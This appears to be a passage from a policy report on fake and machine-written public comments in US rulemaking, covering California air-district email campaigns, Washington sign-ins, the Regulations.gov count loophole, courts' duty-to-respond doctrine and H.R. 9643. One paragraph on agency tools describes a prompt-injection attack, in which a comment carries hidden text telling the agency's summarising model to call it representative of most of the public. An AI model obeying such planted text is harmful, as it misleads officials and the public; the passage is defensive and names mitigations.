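The case that did most to connect fake comments with AI came from Southern California. The evidence that AI was used there is weak, and the evidence of false names is stronger but still thin. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, spent nearly two years on two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

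The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Its story, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reported that public affairs consultant Matt Klink had taken credit for the campaign. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign or how much. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but its link to the firm does not show that it funded the emails.

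The emails had already made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but were made to look like messages from different people. The shared address is weaker evidence than it seems, because an advocacy platform may well send all its users' letters from one address with their permission.

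Staff then wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

If the three people who denied sending emails remembered correctly, the campaign, or somebody using its platform, sent at least three emails without permission. The replies don't establish how common this was. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised emails would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because somebody who has just discovered a forged letter has a stronger reason to reply than somebody who clicked a link and forgot about it. But invented people can't reply, so there may also be forgeries among the emails whose supposed senders didn't answer. The district said it could draw no definite conclusion about the whole batch.

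CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. If so, about one in 25 would have had to agree to send a message, which is possible for a well-targeted campaign on household costs. He denied that CiviClick had used AI for this client, but confirmed that it offers customers AI tools to personalise messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district found the emails suspect after examining their language patterns and metadata, but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The forged names are equally serious whether or not AI wrote the emails.

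The vote was close enough that the emails could have changed the outcome, but no one can separate their effect from that of the other pressure on the board. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. In a sponsored magazine article, Klink said the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting the service and had reason to exaggerate. The board also faced pressure from nearly 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost.

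The board's structure may also have made it easier to sway than a federal agency. Its members are mostly local politicians or appointees who vote on each rule, and a large number of letters can worry a politician who would ignore any one of them. The APA requires federal agencies to answer arguments regardless of how many commenters make them, but it does not apply to a California air district.

Clean-air groups asked the state Attorney General and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. As of Takemura's March 2026 report, neither had announced an investigation.

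### The Bay Area and other local campaigns

The San Francisco area's regional air district had adopted rules to phase out gas water heaters as they wear out, and was considering changes to the rules. According to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the business-backed Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to email board members about the rules. Speak4, like CiviClick, advertises AI features.

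The emails went to board members and were not visible to the public. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of these were sent without the named person's consent. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said "This was forged", according to the Sierra Club (2026). The club campaigned for the rules, but the finding about consent came from the Chronicle.

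This evidence is firmer than the evidence from Southern California because at least ten of the 85 emails (about 12%) were unauthorised, whatever the other senders might say. But it does not cover emails that nobody has obtained.

The group's funding became clearer in October 2026, when *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported the oil company's payment, though that money may not have paid for any particular email. The group claimed victory after staff at the Bay Area Air District recommended delaying the rules, which would eventually cover 2.8 million homes. The district's page on the rule, *Regulation 9 Rule 6*, lists a board meeting on 4 November to consider postponing the start to January 2028 and exempting some low-income owners and homes with space or electrical constraints. Those exemptions address a real objection about cost, so the delay does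 not prove that the emails worked.

Similar cases have been reported elsewhere, but the evidence is thinner. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently emailed them through CiviClick in favour of a gas pipeline, and found that the constituents knew nothing about the emails. In Ohio, officials have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy projects, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

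### Sign-ins against Washington State's income tax

In February 2026, a dispute over false names reached Washington State's legislature. Anyone could use an online form to sign in "pro" or "con" on a bill before a committee hearing, and legislators saw the totals. Most of the entries contained no argument, and the process was not a rulemaking.

The bill would tax personal income above $1 million at 9.9%. Opponents broke the record for sign-ins, with more than 100,000 before the House hearing. State senator Victoria Hunt, who had co-sponsored the bill, then discovered that somebody had signed her in against it. Another entry, made at 4:32 a.m., listed a union leader who supported the tax as opposing it.

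Invest in Washington Now, a group that backed the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 impersonations. It also counted at least 15,573 duplicate entries for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). The form asked for a name and address, but apparently no one checked them. GeekWire reported that the form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, but it evidently did not stop people or programs from entering false names.

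The duplicates are a poor measure of fraud because a person may submit the form twice by accident, and two people may share a name. Republicans, who opposed the tax, said that duplicates appeared on both sides. *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blog post, tested that claim on 123,289 records. It counted a name as legitimate if it appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. That left about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters, so the opposition still led by about ten to one.

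The blogger also argued that suspicious entries were proportionally more common among the tax's supporters. Between 1 and 6 a.m. on 20 February, 934 people apparently signed in to support the tax, and no name appeared twice. The blogger estimated that about 60 names should have repeated. That estimate is doubtful because it is based on repeated names in the daytime records, where the same person may have signed in more than once. Among 934 different people, very few would share a full name. The timing is harder to explain, since few residents register opinions on tax bills overnight, but it does not show who was responsible.

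The method would also miss any fake entered in the daytime. Fakes could explain the whole margin only if about 80,000 of the entries against the tax were false, but the House committee's chair, April Berg, told FOX 13 Seattle that nearly 200 people had contacted lawmakers about false entries (*WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*). In *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026), she called the system "easy to manipulate". Republicans on her committee agreed that somebody had abused it but insisted that the opposition was real.

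The sign-ins did not stop the bill. By 30 March, opponents were preparing a lawsuit against the tax and a referendum to repeal it, according to a news digest from Washington State House Democrats (2026).

### A docket total that anyone could raise by 999,999

Until September 2026, a person could inflate the number of comments on a federal rule without submitting fake comments. Regulations.gov shows the total number of comments received for each docket. When a person attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. Anyone who ticked "yes" could enter a number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added it to the total.

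The site had a legitimate reason to ask how many comments a submission represented. Outdoor Life found that the conservation group Ducks Unlimited had submitted a petition with 100,277 signatures as a single comment on a wildlife docket about draining prairie wetlands. Without some way to record the signatures, the petition would have added only one to the comment total. But the site accepted whatever number the submitter typed.

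In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad showed that one submission can inflate a docket's comment count. On 16 July they sent a single comment to a Bureau of Land Management docket that had 310 comments, claiming to represent 999,999 entities. By the next day the docket's total had passed a million.

Marcum and Haddad were investigating an OMB rule that would give political appointees more power over federal research grants. When comments closed on 13 July, the site showed 496,769 comments, as McKenzie (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics, and news organisations including the New York Times reported about 500,000. Marcum and Haddad guessed that the true number was close to the roughly 50,000 that OMB had posted by then. Their guess was too low, as OMB went on to post 164,654, about a third of the total shown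 on the site.

Nobody has shown what made up the other 332,000. Some may be genuine petition signatures, and others may be invented numbers. The error did not reverse the balance of opinion on the rule. Tech Policy Press reported that about 94% of the first 51,000 comments opposed it, and that only about 16% of all the comments were form letters.

In Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, the two researchers compared the comments received and posted on a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most of the totals matched closely. These dockets, some from the sample and some that they examined separately, did not:

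| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an invented number |
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Unknown mix of petitions and invented numbers |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | EPA posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones |
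| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Probably an invented number |

The aircraft order shows that motive may matter little in fake-comment campaigns. Such orders normally attract a handful of comments from people in the industry, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by claiming 656,575 comments.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. On 10 September it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including those not yet published. Marcum and Haddad dated the changes from copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive, but could not tell whether their own test had prompted the fix. Under the new form, a petition like Ducks Unlimited's presumably counts as one submission, so a large membership group may now tell its supporters to write separately. A researcher who replied to the July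 post warned of this. He had checked attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and reported that established organisations had not inflated their numbers.

Large comment totals attract attention partly because they used to be rare. Marcum and Paine found that published comments on rulemaking dockets averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of dockets account for much of the growth. The totals can still mislead readers about which recent rules drew a strong public response, because the agency left the old counts in place.

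## Do machine-written comments change what an agency must read and answer?

An agency must answer the significant comments on a proposal, but it does not have to count how many comments are for or against it. Section 553 of the APA requires it to consider "the relevant matter presented", and an objection can be relevant whether an engineer or a program wrote it. A paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, describes the duty as covering comments "regardless of who from and regardless of form".

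An agency has weak grounds for ignoring machine-written comments just because section 553 invites "interested persons" to take part. A program is not a person, but somebody ran it, and that person may care a great deal about the rule. Under *State Farm*, an agency also may not overlook an important aspect of the problem, and a flaw in a cost estimate is just as important if it was first identified by a program.

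*The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains why the sender's identity matters so little. A rulemaking has no parties, and the agency owes its duties to the public at large, not to each commenter. A preamble often does not name who raised a point and may answer many comments at once. Someone who sues can generally rely on a point that another commenter raised. If a chatbot had proposed the compromise on tyre-pressure alarms, the drivers' union could still use it against the agency in court. The sender's identity matters more when a comment rests on personal experience, as with the social worker whom Weiss's bot invented.

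### Which comments need an answer

The Supreme Court stated the duty in one sentence of *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments", though the case was not about that duty. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices unanimously rejected a lower-court doctrine that required agencies to use notice and comment before significantly revising an interpretive rule.

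Lower courts had long treated answering comments as part of arbitrary-and-capricious review. According to Levin, *Perez* was the first case in which the Supreme Court called it a procedural duty under the APA. He concedes that section 553 explicitly requires agencies only to consider comments, and that an agency could consider a comment without answering it. He defends the duty as a way to ensure that agencies do consider them.

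The usual test for a significant comment comes from a 1977 D.C. Circuit decision. According to Corcoran's *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2023), the comment must be relevant, and adopting its point must either require a change to the proposal or cast doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. Speculation without facts or a policy argument behind it does not count. Levin adds that agencies also need not answer comments that are too obscure to understand or that bury their point in a long advocacy document.

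Courts can apply the test to the same comment and disagree about whether it needed an answer. The Treasury had a rule on tax deductions for people who permanently give up the right to develop their land. A conservation group warned that one provision, on who gets the money if the arrangement ends, might deter donors. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury had answered this too briefly. A year later the Sixth Circuit held that the comment was too general to need an answer. Each court spent several pages on the question, and Levin thinks it isn't obvious which was right. Since two appeals courts disagreed about one comment, an agency can't expect software to draw a clear line when sorting thousands.

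### The sentence that stopped a smog rule

The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how much can depend on one comment. The EPA had set the emission limits in its smog plan at the point where extra spending would do little more to clean the air downwind. An industry coalition complained that the EPA had proposed the plan before finally rejecting the states' own plans. The coalition wrote that if the agency changed its mind about any of those, it would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution".

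Five justices read this sentence, along with similar comments, as a warning that the limits might not make sense if fewer states took part. The EPA had added a clause to the final rule that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. It argued that the clause showed it had considered the problem. Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA published a full explanation in 2024, after the Supreme Court had heard the case, but under the Clean Air Act that was too late.

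Justice Barrett, in dissent, thought the majority had attributed to the commenters an objection they had not made. She pointed out that the EPA had taken the coalition's sentence as an objection to the order of its actions, and had answered that objection. Fortin, in a paper titled *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, also criticises the Court for stopping the rule over "a single oblique reference". Levin uses the case to illustrate the danger of too aggressively enforcing the duty to respond to comments, though he would keep the duty.

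The ruling was only an emergency order, and the majority accepted that the EPA did not have to analyse every possible combination of states. But it is a serious warning for an agency that relies on summaries. EPA staff had found and read the comment and described it as a complaint about timing, which four justices considered correct. A model that produced the same description would look accurate in almost any test. The agency still lost because the majority thought the comment implied something the description left out.

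### How the FCC dealt with its fake comments

When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, about 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. The agency refused to postpone the repeal over the fake comments. Decker's *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* quotes the final order, which dismissed the suspicious submissions as "non-substantive comments (on which the Commission did not rely)". In a later letter, the FCC explained that it had not relied on or cited comments that merely declared support or opposition under many different names. It had invited people who complained about false comments in their names to file their own statements.

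The D.C. Circuit reviewed the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) and upheld most of it. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand*, the court struck down the FCC's attempt to override state net neutrality laws. It also sent the order back because the agency had failed to consider how the repeal would affect public safety, companies' access to utility poles, and Lifeline, a programme that subsidises phone and internet service for people on low incomes. Neither ruling against the FCC was based on fake comments.

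Millions of fake declarations of opinion did not give the court a ground for overturning the repeal, but the FCC had to reconsider because it had neglected three specific subjects. This is what one would expect if comments are not votes. However, the FCC could call the fakes "non-substantive" only because they contained so little argument. If the marketing companies had used a modern language model to put a different technical objection into each of their 8.5 million comments, the agency would have had to work out which objections mattered.

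### Duplicates and distinct arguments

If the proposal to repeal the tyre-pressure rule drew 20,000 comments and an official needed five minutes to read each one, the reading would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a month for ten people. Corcoran cites research finding that the EPA's significant rules in 1989 drew an average of 25 comments each, which would take about two hours to read at the same speed. Most rules still attract few comments, but Marcum and Paine found that dockets with thousands are becoming more common.

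If the 20,000 comments came from campaigns using form letters, software could remove most of the work. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) reported that 25 phrases were enough to identify 90% of the comments in a sample. At that rate, staff would read one copy of each letter and the 2,000 other comments. ACUS advised in 2011 that the APA does not require an agency to have a person read every identical or nearly identical comment, and Levin treats that as a sensible concession to the volume.

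Staff still need to check form letters for additions. A driver may sign a union's form letter and add a paragraph about a burst tyre, and that paragraph could be the best evidence in the docket. Simple software can compare each copy with the original letter and flag any new text.

Swapping synonyms makes comments harder to identify as duplicates but raises no new point that the agency must answer. Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC* estimated that one such text had about 3.5 billion possible versions, but they all made the same argument, so one answer would have covered them.

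A language model can instead write 20,000 comments that make different arguments, such as objections to the agency's discount rate, its crash statistics, or its reading of the statute. Text matching would not group these comments because they share hardly any wording, so a person or program has to interpret each one before deciding where it belongs.

| How staff handle 20,000 comments | Comments a person reads | Hours at five minutes each | Comments nobody reads |
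|---|---|---|---|
| They read everything | 20,000 | 1,667 | None |
| 90% are copies of 25 form letters, so they read one of each and all the rest | 2,025 | 169 | 17,975 copies |
| All are different, so a model sorts them into 200 arguments and staff read three comments on each | 600 | 50 | 19,400 different comments |

The last method takes the least time but leaves the most unread material that could matter in court. Five minutes is also optimistic for a technical comment. If a comment calculates a cost from a cited study, someone may need an hour to find the study and check the calculation. At that rate, 20,000 comments would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people.

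Many machine-written comments would be too speculative to need an answer, and others would overlap. But a model can easily make a weak point look substantial by adding a figure and a citation, and checking them takes longer than inventing them. Spangher and colleagues found that models also range more widely over a proposal than people do.

An agency that misses a significant comment among the 20,000 gives challengers an argument against the rule, even if they did not write the comment. Their lawyers could find the omission without reading the whole docket by giving a model the comments and the preamble and asking which points the agency left unanswered. A court might find the omission harmless, but the agency would still have to defend it.

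The doctrine about buried arguments gives agencies only modest protection. A court could extend it from a point hidden in one long document to a point hidden among thousands of machine-written letters. But a person who sends a clear one-page letter has hidden nothing, and it would be unfair to deny her an answer because someone else flooded the docket.

Bombarding an agency with comments for strategic advantage is a tactic older than language models. Levin cites research by Wagner and others arguing that well-funded groups can do this. Such groups used to need lawyers and consultants to write detailed comments, which limited how many they could send, but a language model removes much of that cost.

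### Have mass campaigns changed federal rules?

There is little sign that the largest comment campaigns changed rules through sheer volume. For *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, a study for ACUS, Balla and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at the EPA, the FCC, the Transportation Department and the CFPB, and officials who run the government's shared comment system. They concluded that these three kinds of comments were not a crisis and did not generally undermine the integrity of rulemaking. They knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm to particular rules or to the system. Balla had earlier argued that most mass campaigns come from legitimate advocacy groups, according to Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020).

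Balla and colleagues report that on nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the net neutrality docket in the same second. An official doesn't need a sophisticated detector to notice that, and the comments contained few new arguments for the agency to consider.

How officials read comments may also explain the weak influence of campaigns. Levin summarises a study by Weinberg, who found that officials pay closest attention to industry and other experienced participants. Marcum and Paine, who both handled comments in federal jobs, observe that a large number of comments can hide the few with information that could improve a rule.

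The 2020 interviews did not use a representative sample of staff, and an official who had been swayed by the number of comments would have a good legal reason not to say so. The evidence also concerns simple letters. A campaign of 20,000 detailed comments might have much more influence, because it would resemble the industry submissions that officials do read closely.

### What the agencies' tools do

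Agencies will want software to help read comments if software can write them faster than people can read them. The tools in use mostly sort comments. Lee reported in August 2026 that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Transportation Department's software also detects sentiment.

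Whether an agency must answer a comment depends on the points it raises, not on its sentiment or whether it supports the rule. A commenter might write, "I support this rule, but your table counts the same costs twice." A tool like the CDC's would correctly record the comment as supportive, but the agency would still have to answer the point about the table. Knowing how many people are on each side can help an agency understand the politics of a rule, but not find the comments it must answer.

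The EPA says it uses AI to pick out substantive comments and group their arguments, which is closer to what the law requires. Less is known about how the Office of Personnel Management uses AI, which has drawn questions and a lawsuit. DOGE's plan remains the most extreme, allowing 0.01 seconds of human review per comment by Ascher and Lewis's calculation.

Najera and colleagues found error rates of 4% to 7% when models sorted support from opposition. At those rates, a model would misclassify 800 to 1,400 comments in a docket of 20,000. That matters little if the agency isn't tallying comments for and against the rule. Neither these error rates nor the models' disagreement over themes shows how often a model overlooks a significant comment, which is the error most likely to lead a court to set aside the rule.

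An agency could measure that error by having experienced staff mark the significant comments in an old rule's docket without the model's help, then checking which ones the model missed. Dockets in which a court later found an unanswered comment would make an especially hard test, although a model whose training data covered the case would have an unfair advantage.

### When is a summary too skewed?

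Agency heads have never had to read every comment themselves. The law lets them rely on staff summaries, within limits. In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit warned that decision-makers who rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach their duty to consider comments.

The warning should apply at least as strongly to a model's summary. When staff write a skewed summary, the official may still hear what it omits from colleagues who have read the comments, but there may be no such colleagues when a model writes it.

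A model can skew a summary by merging an unusual argument into a broad category, or by following a prompt that asks only for comments supporting the agency's position. It may also give more weight to whichever side sent more comments, as Raso suspected his model did, which would lead the agency to treat comments as votes without having decided to.

A summary can mislead even if it gives each view space in proportion to the number of comments. Suppose 19,800 of the comments on the tyre-pressure repeal discuss cost, and 200 urge the agency to keep alarms on long-distance coaches. A proportionate ten-page summary would spend a tenth of a page on the coaches. It would describe the docket accurately, but most of the agency's legal risk lies in the coach comments, because they propose an alternative that the agency must explain rejecting.

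The court's phrase sets a high bar, though. A challenger would have to see the summary to prove it was skewed, and the agency could try to withhold it under *Montrose*. She would more likely succeed by using public documents to find a significant comment that the agency did not answer in the preamble.

### Checking a model's reading

The simplest safeguard is for staff to read a random sample of the comments a model has set aside. This catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose the model marks 1,000 of the 20,000 comments as significant, staff read all of those, and the model has missed 20 significant comments among the other 19,000. If staff read 300 of the 19,000 at random, which takes 25 hours, they have about a 73% chance of finding none of the 20. They would have to read roughly 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

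Finding no missed points in a sample of 300 is therefore weak reassurance. That result is statistically consistent with the model having missed significant points in up to about 1% of the comments it set aside, or 190 here. A 1% error rate would be excellent for a tool that counts opinions, but an agency that has to answer every significant comment could lose in court over a single one it missed.

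Staff can do better by choosing which comments to read. They could run several models and read every comment that the models classify differently. They could also read the comments that fit no group, and those that contain data, propose an alternative or cite a particular section of the rule. A summary is most likely to fail on these outliers. Staff might still miss a comment like the one in *Ohio*, since a model could group it, with high confidence, with other complaints about timing. They should therefore read in full the comments from the states and companies most likely to sue, even though a court may also consider points that other commenters raised.

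The agency also has to assume that some commenters will try to manipulate the model. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the documents they process, a weakness called prompt injection. A commenter could attach a file with invisible text telling the model to describe the comment as representative of most of the public. Removing hidden text and keeping the model's instructions separate from the comments reduces the risk, but having a person read the original is better protection.

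Thevenard, a researcher at George Washington University, recommends human review, published prompts and methods, and regular audits, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review*. Publication would be most useful if the agency also posted which group the model assigned each comment to. The drivers' union could then see that the model had put its compromise under "general opposition" and complain before the rule became final.

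Corcoran compares AI sorting to cost-benefit analysis, in which agencies express the effects of a rule in money. Both make large amounts of information manageable but can hide judgments inside a technical method. He wants agencies to apply to AI the checks that scholars and officials developed for cost-benefit analysis, including enough openness for outsiders to examine the method and find its mistakes.

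ACUS may turn some of these ideas into recommendations. In April 2026 it sought a consultant for a project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked the public how agencies should process them. ACUS recommendations do not bind agencies, but courts and officials consult them.

### When machines answer machines

A campaign's model could write the 20,000 comments, the agency's model could sort them and draft the replies, and an official could sign the result after 12 minutes. Aida fears that rulemaking could become "a total pretense" in this way, with machines "speaking" to other machines and no person in between.

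Some of the value of public comment could survive. Corcoran separates the "output value" of comments, the information that improves the agency's decision, from their "input value", what taking part is worth to the people who comment. If one of the campaign's comments shows that the agency counted the $40 million cost twice, and the agency's model passes it to an engineer who corrects the figure, the rule improves. Two good models might catch more errors than a tired team of lawyers. But this works only if somebody at the agency is willing to change the rule. If the prompt tells the model to rebut every criticism, the output value is lost too.

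The input value is harder to save. The 20,000 comments may include a letter that a coach driver spent an evening writing about a burst tyre on a motorway. Levin quotes a passage in which Mashaw says that one purpose of giving reasons is to treat people as entitled to take part in a dialogue about policy. The driver may receive a fluent and even accurate reply, but she has not had a dialogue with anyone. Corcoran expects AI sorting to make decisions more accurate but to reduce deliberation over individual comments and minority views. He still favours using it, partly because grouping many short comments may let an agency respond to concerns that no single comment expressed well enough to require an answer.

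The law probably would not recognize the driver's loss. Levin doubts that she could sue merely because the agency ignored her letter, since the Supreme Court held in 2009 that a person cannot sue over the loss of a procedural right without some concrete harm. If the rule did harm her, a court would still ask whether the preamble answered her point, not whether anyone had read her letter, unless she could prove how the agency had handled it.

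The law relies heavily on an agency's written answer to comments, as Levin's discussion of *Little Sisters* shows. He thinks the Supreme Court was right not to test whether officials had open minds, but that its opinion would have been more convincing if it had stressed their duty to respond. Enforcing that duty, he argues, makes an agency pay enough attention to comments to reply to their significant arguments. An agency can now use an AI model to write those replies without its officials paying that attention.

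If AI makes replies easier to write, the procedure could also become harder to reform. Critics have long argued that notice and comment takes too much of agencies' time. Aida points out that this argument is weaker if AI makes compliance easy, so Congress and the courts might keep requirements that no longer improve rules. Large numbers of distinct, technical comments would have the opposite effect, because an agency that took its duty seriously would still have to check the arguments, however quickly a model could draft the answers.

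## Would disclosure and identity rules for commenters work?

Most proposals for dealing with fake comments try to establish that a human submitted the comment, that the person named on it agreed to it, or that a person wrote the text. A comment can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a forger can personally write and submit a comment under the name of someone who never agreed to it.

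Three imagined submissions on the tyre-pressure repeal help to test the proposals:

- A marketing company files 10,000 copies of one letter under names from a consumer list, much as happened at the FCC in 2017.
- A consultant's platform uses a language model to write 10,000 different letters for people in its database. Some of them clicked a link to agree, and others may never have heard of the campaign.
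- A retired mechanic thinks the agency has overstated the cost of the alarms and asks a model for help. The model points out that the figure of $40 million a year assumes a set lasts only two years. If a set lasts eight, the figure is four times too high. She checks the arithmetic and sends the one-page comment that the model drafted.

A good rule would stop the copied letters, separate the platform's real supporters from its forgeries and leave the mechanic alone.

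### What H.R. 9643 would require

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, which Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced on 13 July 2026. It would amend the E-Government Act of 2002, under which agencies accept comments online.

The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments by different signatories. A computer-generated comment is one whose substance is "primarily generated by computer software", including AI. For every comment that arrives electronically, an agency would have to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted it. The agency would also have to decide, as far as practicable, whether it was a mass comment, and label the public copy if so. Other duties would follow, counted from the day the bill became law:

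| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 240 days | OMB issues guidance on checking for humans and on finding and labelling mass comments |
| One year | Each agency sets a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments, then publishes it within 60 days |
| 18 months | Agencies update their websites to comply |
| Two years | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports on how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are |

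The deadlines are in an awkward order, because agencies would have to decide how to treat computer-generated comments a year before the GAO had to advise them on recognising such comments.

The labels would also miss the hardest cases because the bill requires them only for mass comments. The platform's 10,000 letters make different arguments, so they are probably not "substantively identical" and would need no label, even though a model wrote them. The mechanic's comment may count as computer-generated, since the model found the flaw in the agency's estimate, but the bill requires no label for that. The farmer's comment would fall outside the definition of computer-generated because she used ChatGPT only to improve her English and the substance was hers.

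Higgins told the committee that many of the repetitive comments that had led to the bill came from "false profiles", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Yet the bill contains nothing on false names. It would not require agencies to ask whether the person named on a comment had agreed to it, or to remove the name of someone who complained.

The bill also has a clause that preserves agencies' consideration of mass comments, but no equivalent clause for computer-generated ones. An agency might therefore adopt a policy of giving machine-written comments little weight and argue in court that Congress had allowed this. That argument is weak, since the bill would leave section 553 of the APA unchanged.

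The bill covers only comments on federal rules under section 553. It would have applied to the FCC's net neutrality docket, but not to the Medicaid waiver that Weiss used for his experiment, the air-quality boards in California, or the Washington State legislature's sign-in form.

Higgins's text is almost identical to that of H.R. 7528, a 2024 bill that did not become law. Both H.R. 9643 as introduced and the House Oversight Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024) to H.R. 7528 would have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment, marked with the number of copies received. In July 2026 the committee's chairman, James Comer, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which dropped that option and left the rest of the bill largely unchanged.

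Posting every letter from a mass campaign, instead of one sample, helps people whose names the campaign has stolen. If an agency posts one sample for 10,000 letters, the other 9,999 people cannot find their names in the docket, and outside analysts cannot look for patterns like the ones that exposed the comments on ATF's proposal.

Higgins said the committee had amended the bill to address Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose" it. The committee approved it on 22 July by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

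### What ACUS recommended

Five years earlier, ACUS had covered more ground. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) contains 17 recommendations and deals separately with each kind of comment:

- For mass comments, the General Services Administration should offer agencies a common tool for grouping duplicates. An agency may post one example of identical letters, but its reported total should include all of them.
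- For computer-generated comments, agencies should, where feasible, flag the ones they identify or store them separately. They should also use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting the comment. If an agency relies on a comment it knows to be computer-generated, the final rule should disclose this.
- For falsely attributed comments, agencies should let people report comments filed in their names, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove or anonymise them. An agency that relies on such a comment should keep an anonymised copy in the docket.

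ACUS recommended software that checks whether a commenter is human, but not technology that makes commenters prove their identities. It also declined to decide how much weight agencies should give to different kinds of comments.

Some of this advice is outdated. In 2021, ACUS reasonably expected computer-generated comments to have limited value, or at least a different value from other comments, but the mechanic's comment does not fit that expectation. Storing such comments separately also makes it easier for staff to overlook a good one.

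Three ACUS senior fellows attached statements that disagree about what the problem is. Pierce traced all three kinds of comment to the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a popular vote. He wanted ACUS to consider discouraging mass comments, and May largely agreed. Campaigns would have less reason to buy millions of comments if they stopped believing that the number matters.

Mendelson also rejected the idea of a plebiscite but thought that ordinary people's views can still be relevant. Many statutes call for agencies to weigh values as well as data. She cited a Coast Guard plan for live-fire zones on the Great Lakes, which the agency thought was justified but eventually abandoned. In her view, properly seeking comments would have revealed strong public resistance. If she is right, forged comments can do harm even when they contain no new argument, because they can mislead an agency about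 public resistance.

ACUS's new project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including how they buy and use AI tools, according to Notice & Comment. Members would vote on any recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028. PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) lists 28 December 2026 as the deadline for responding to ACUS's October request for comments. H.R. 9643 could therefore take effect, and its first guidance could appear, before ACUS finishes.

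### Proof of consent

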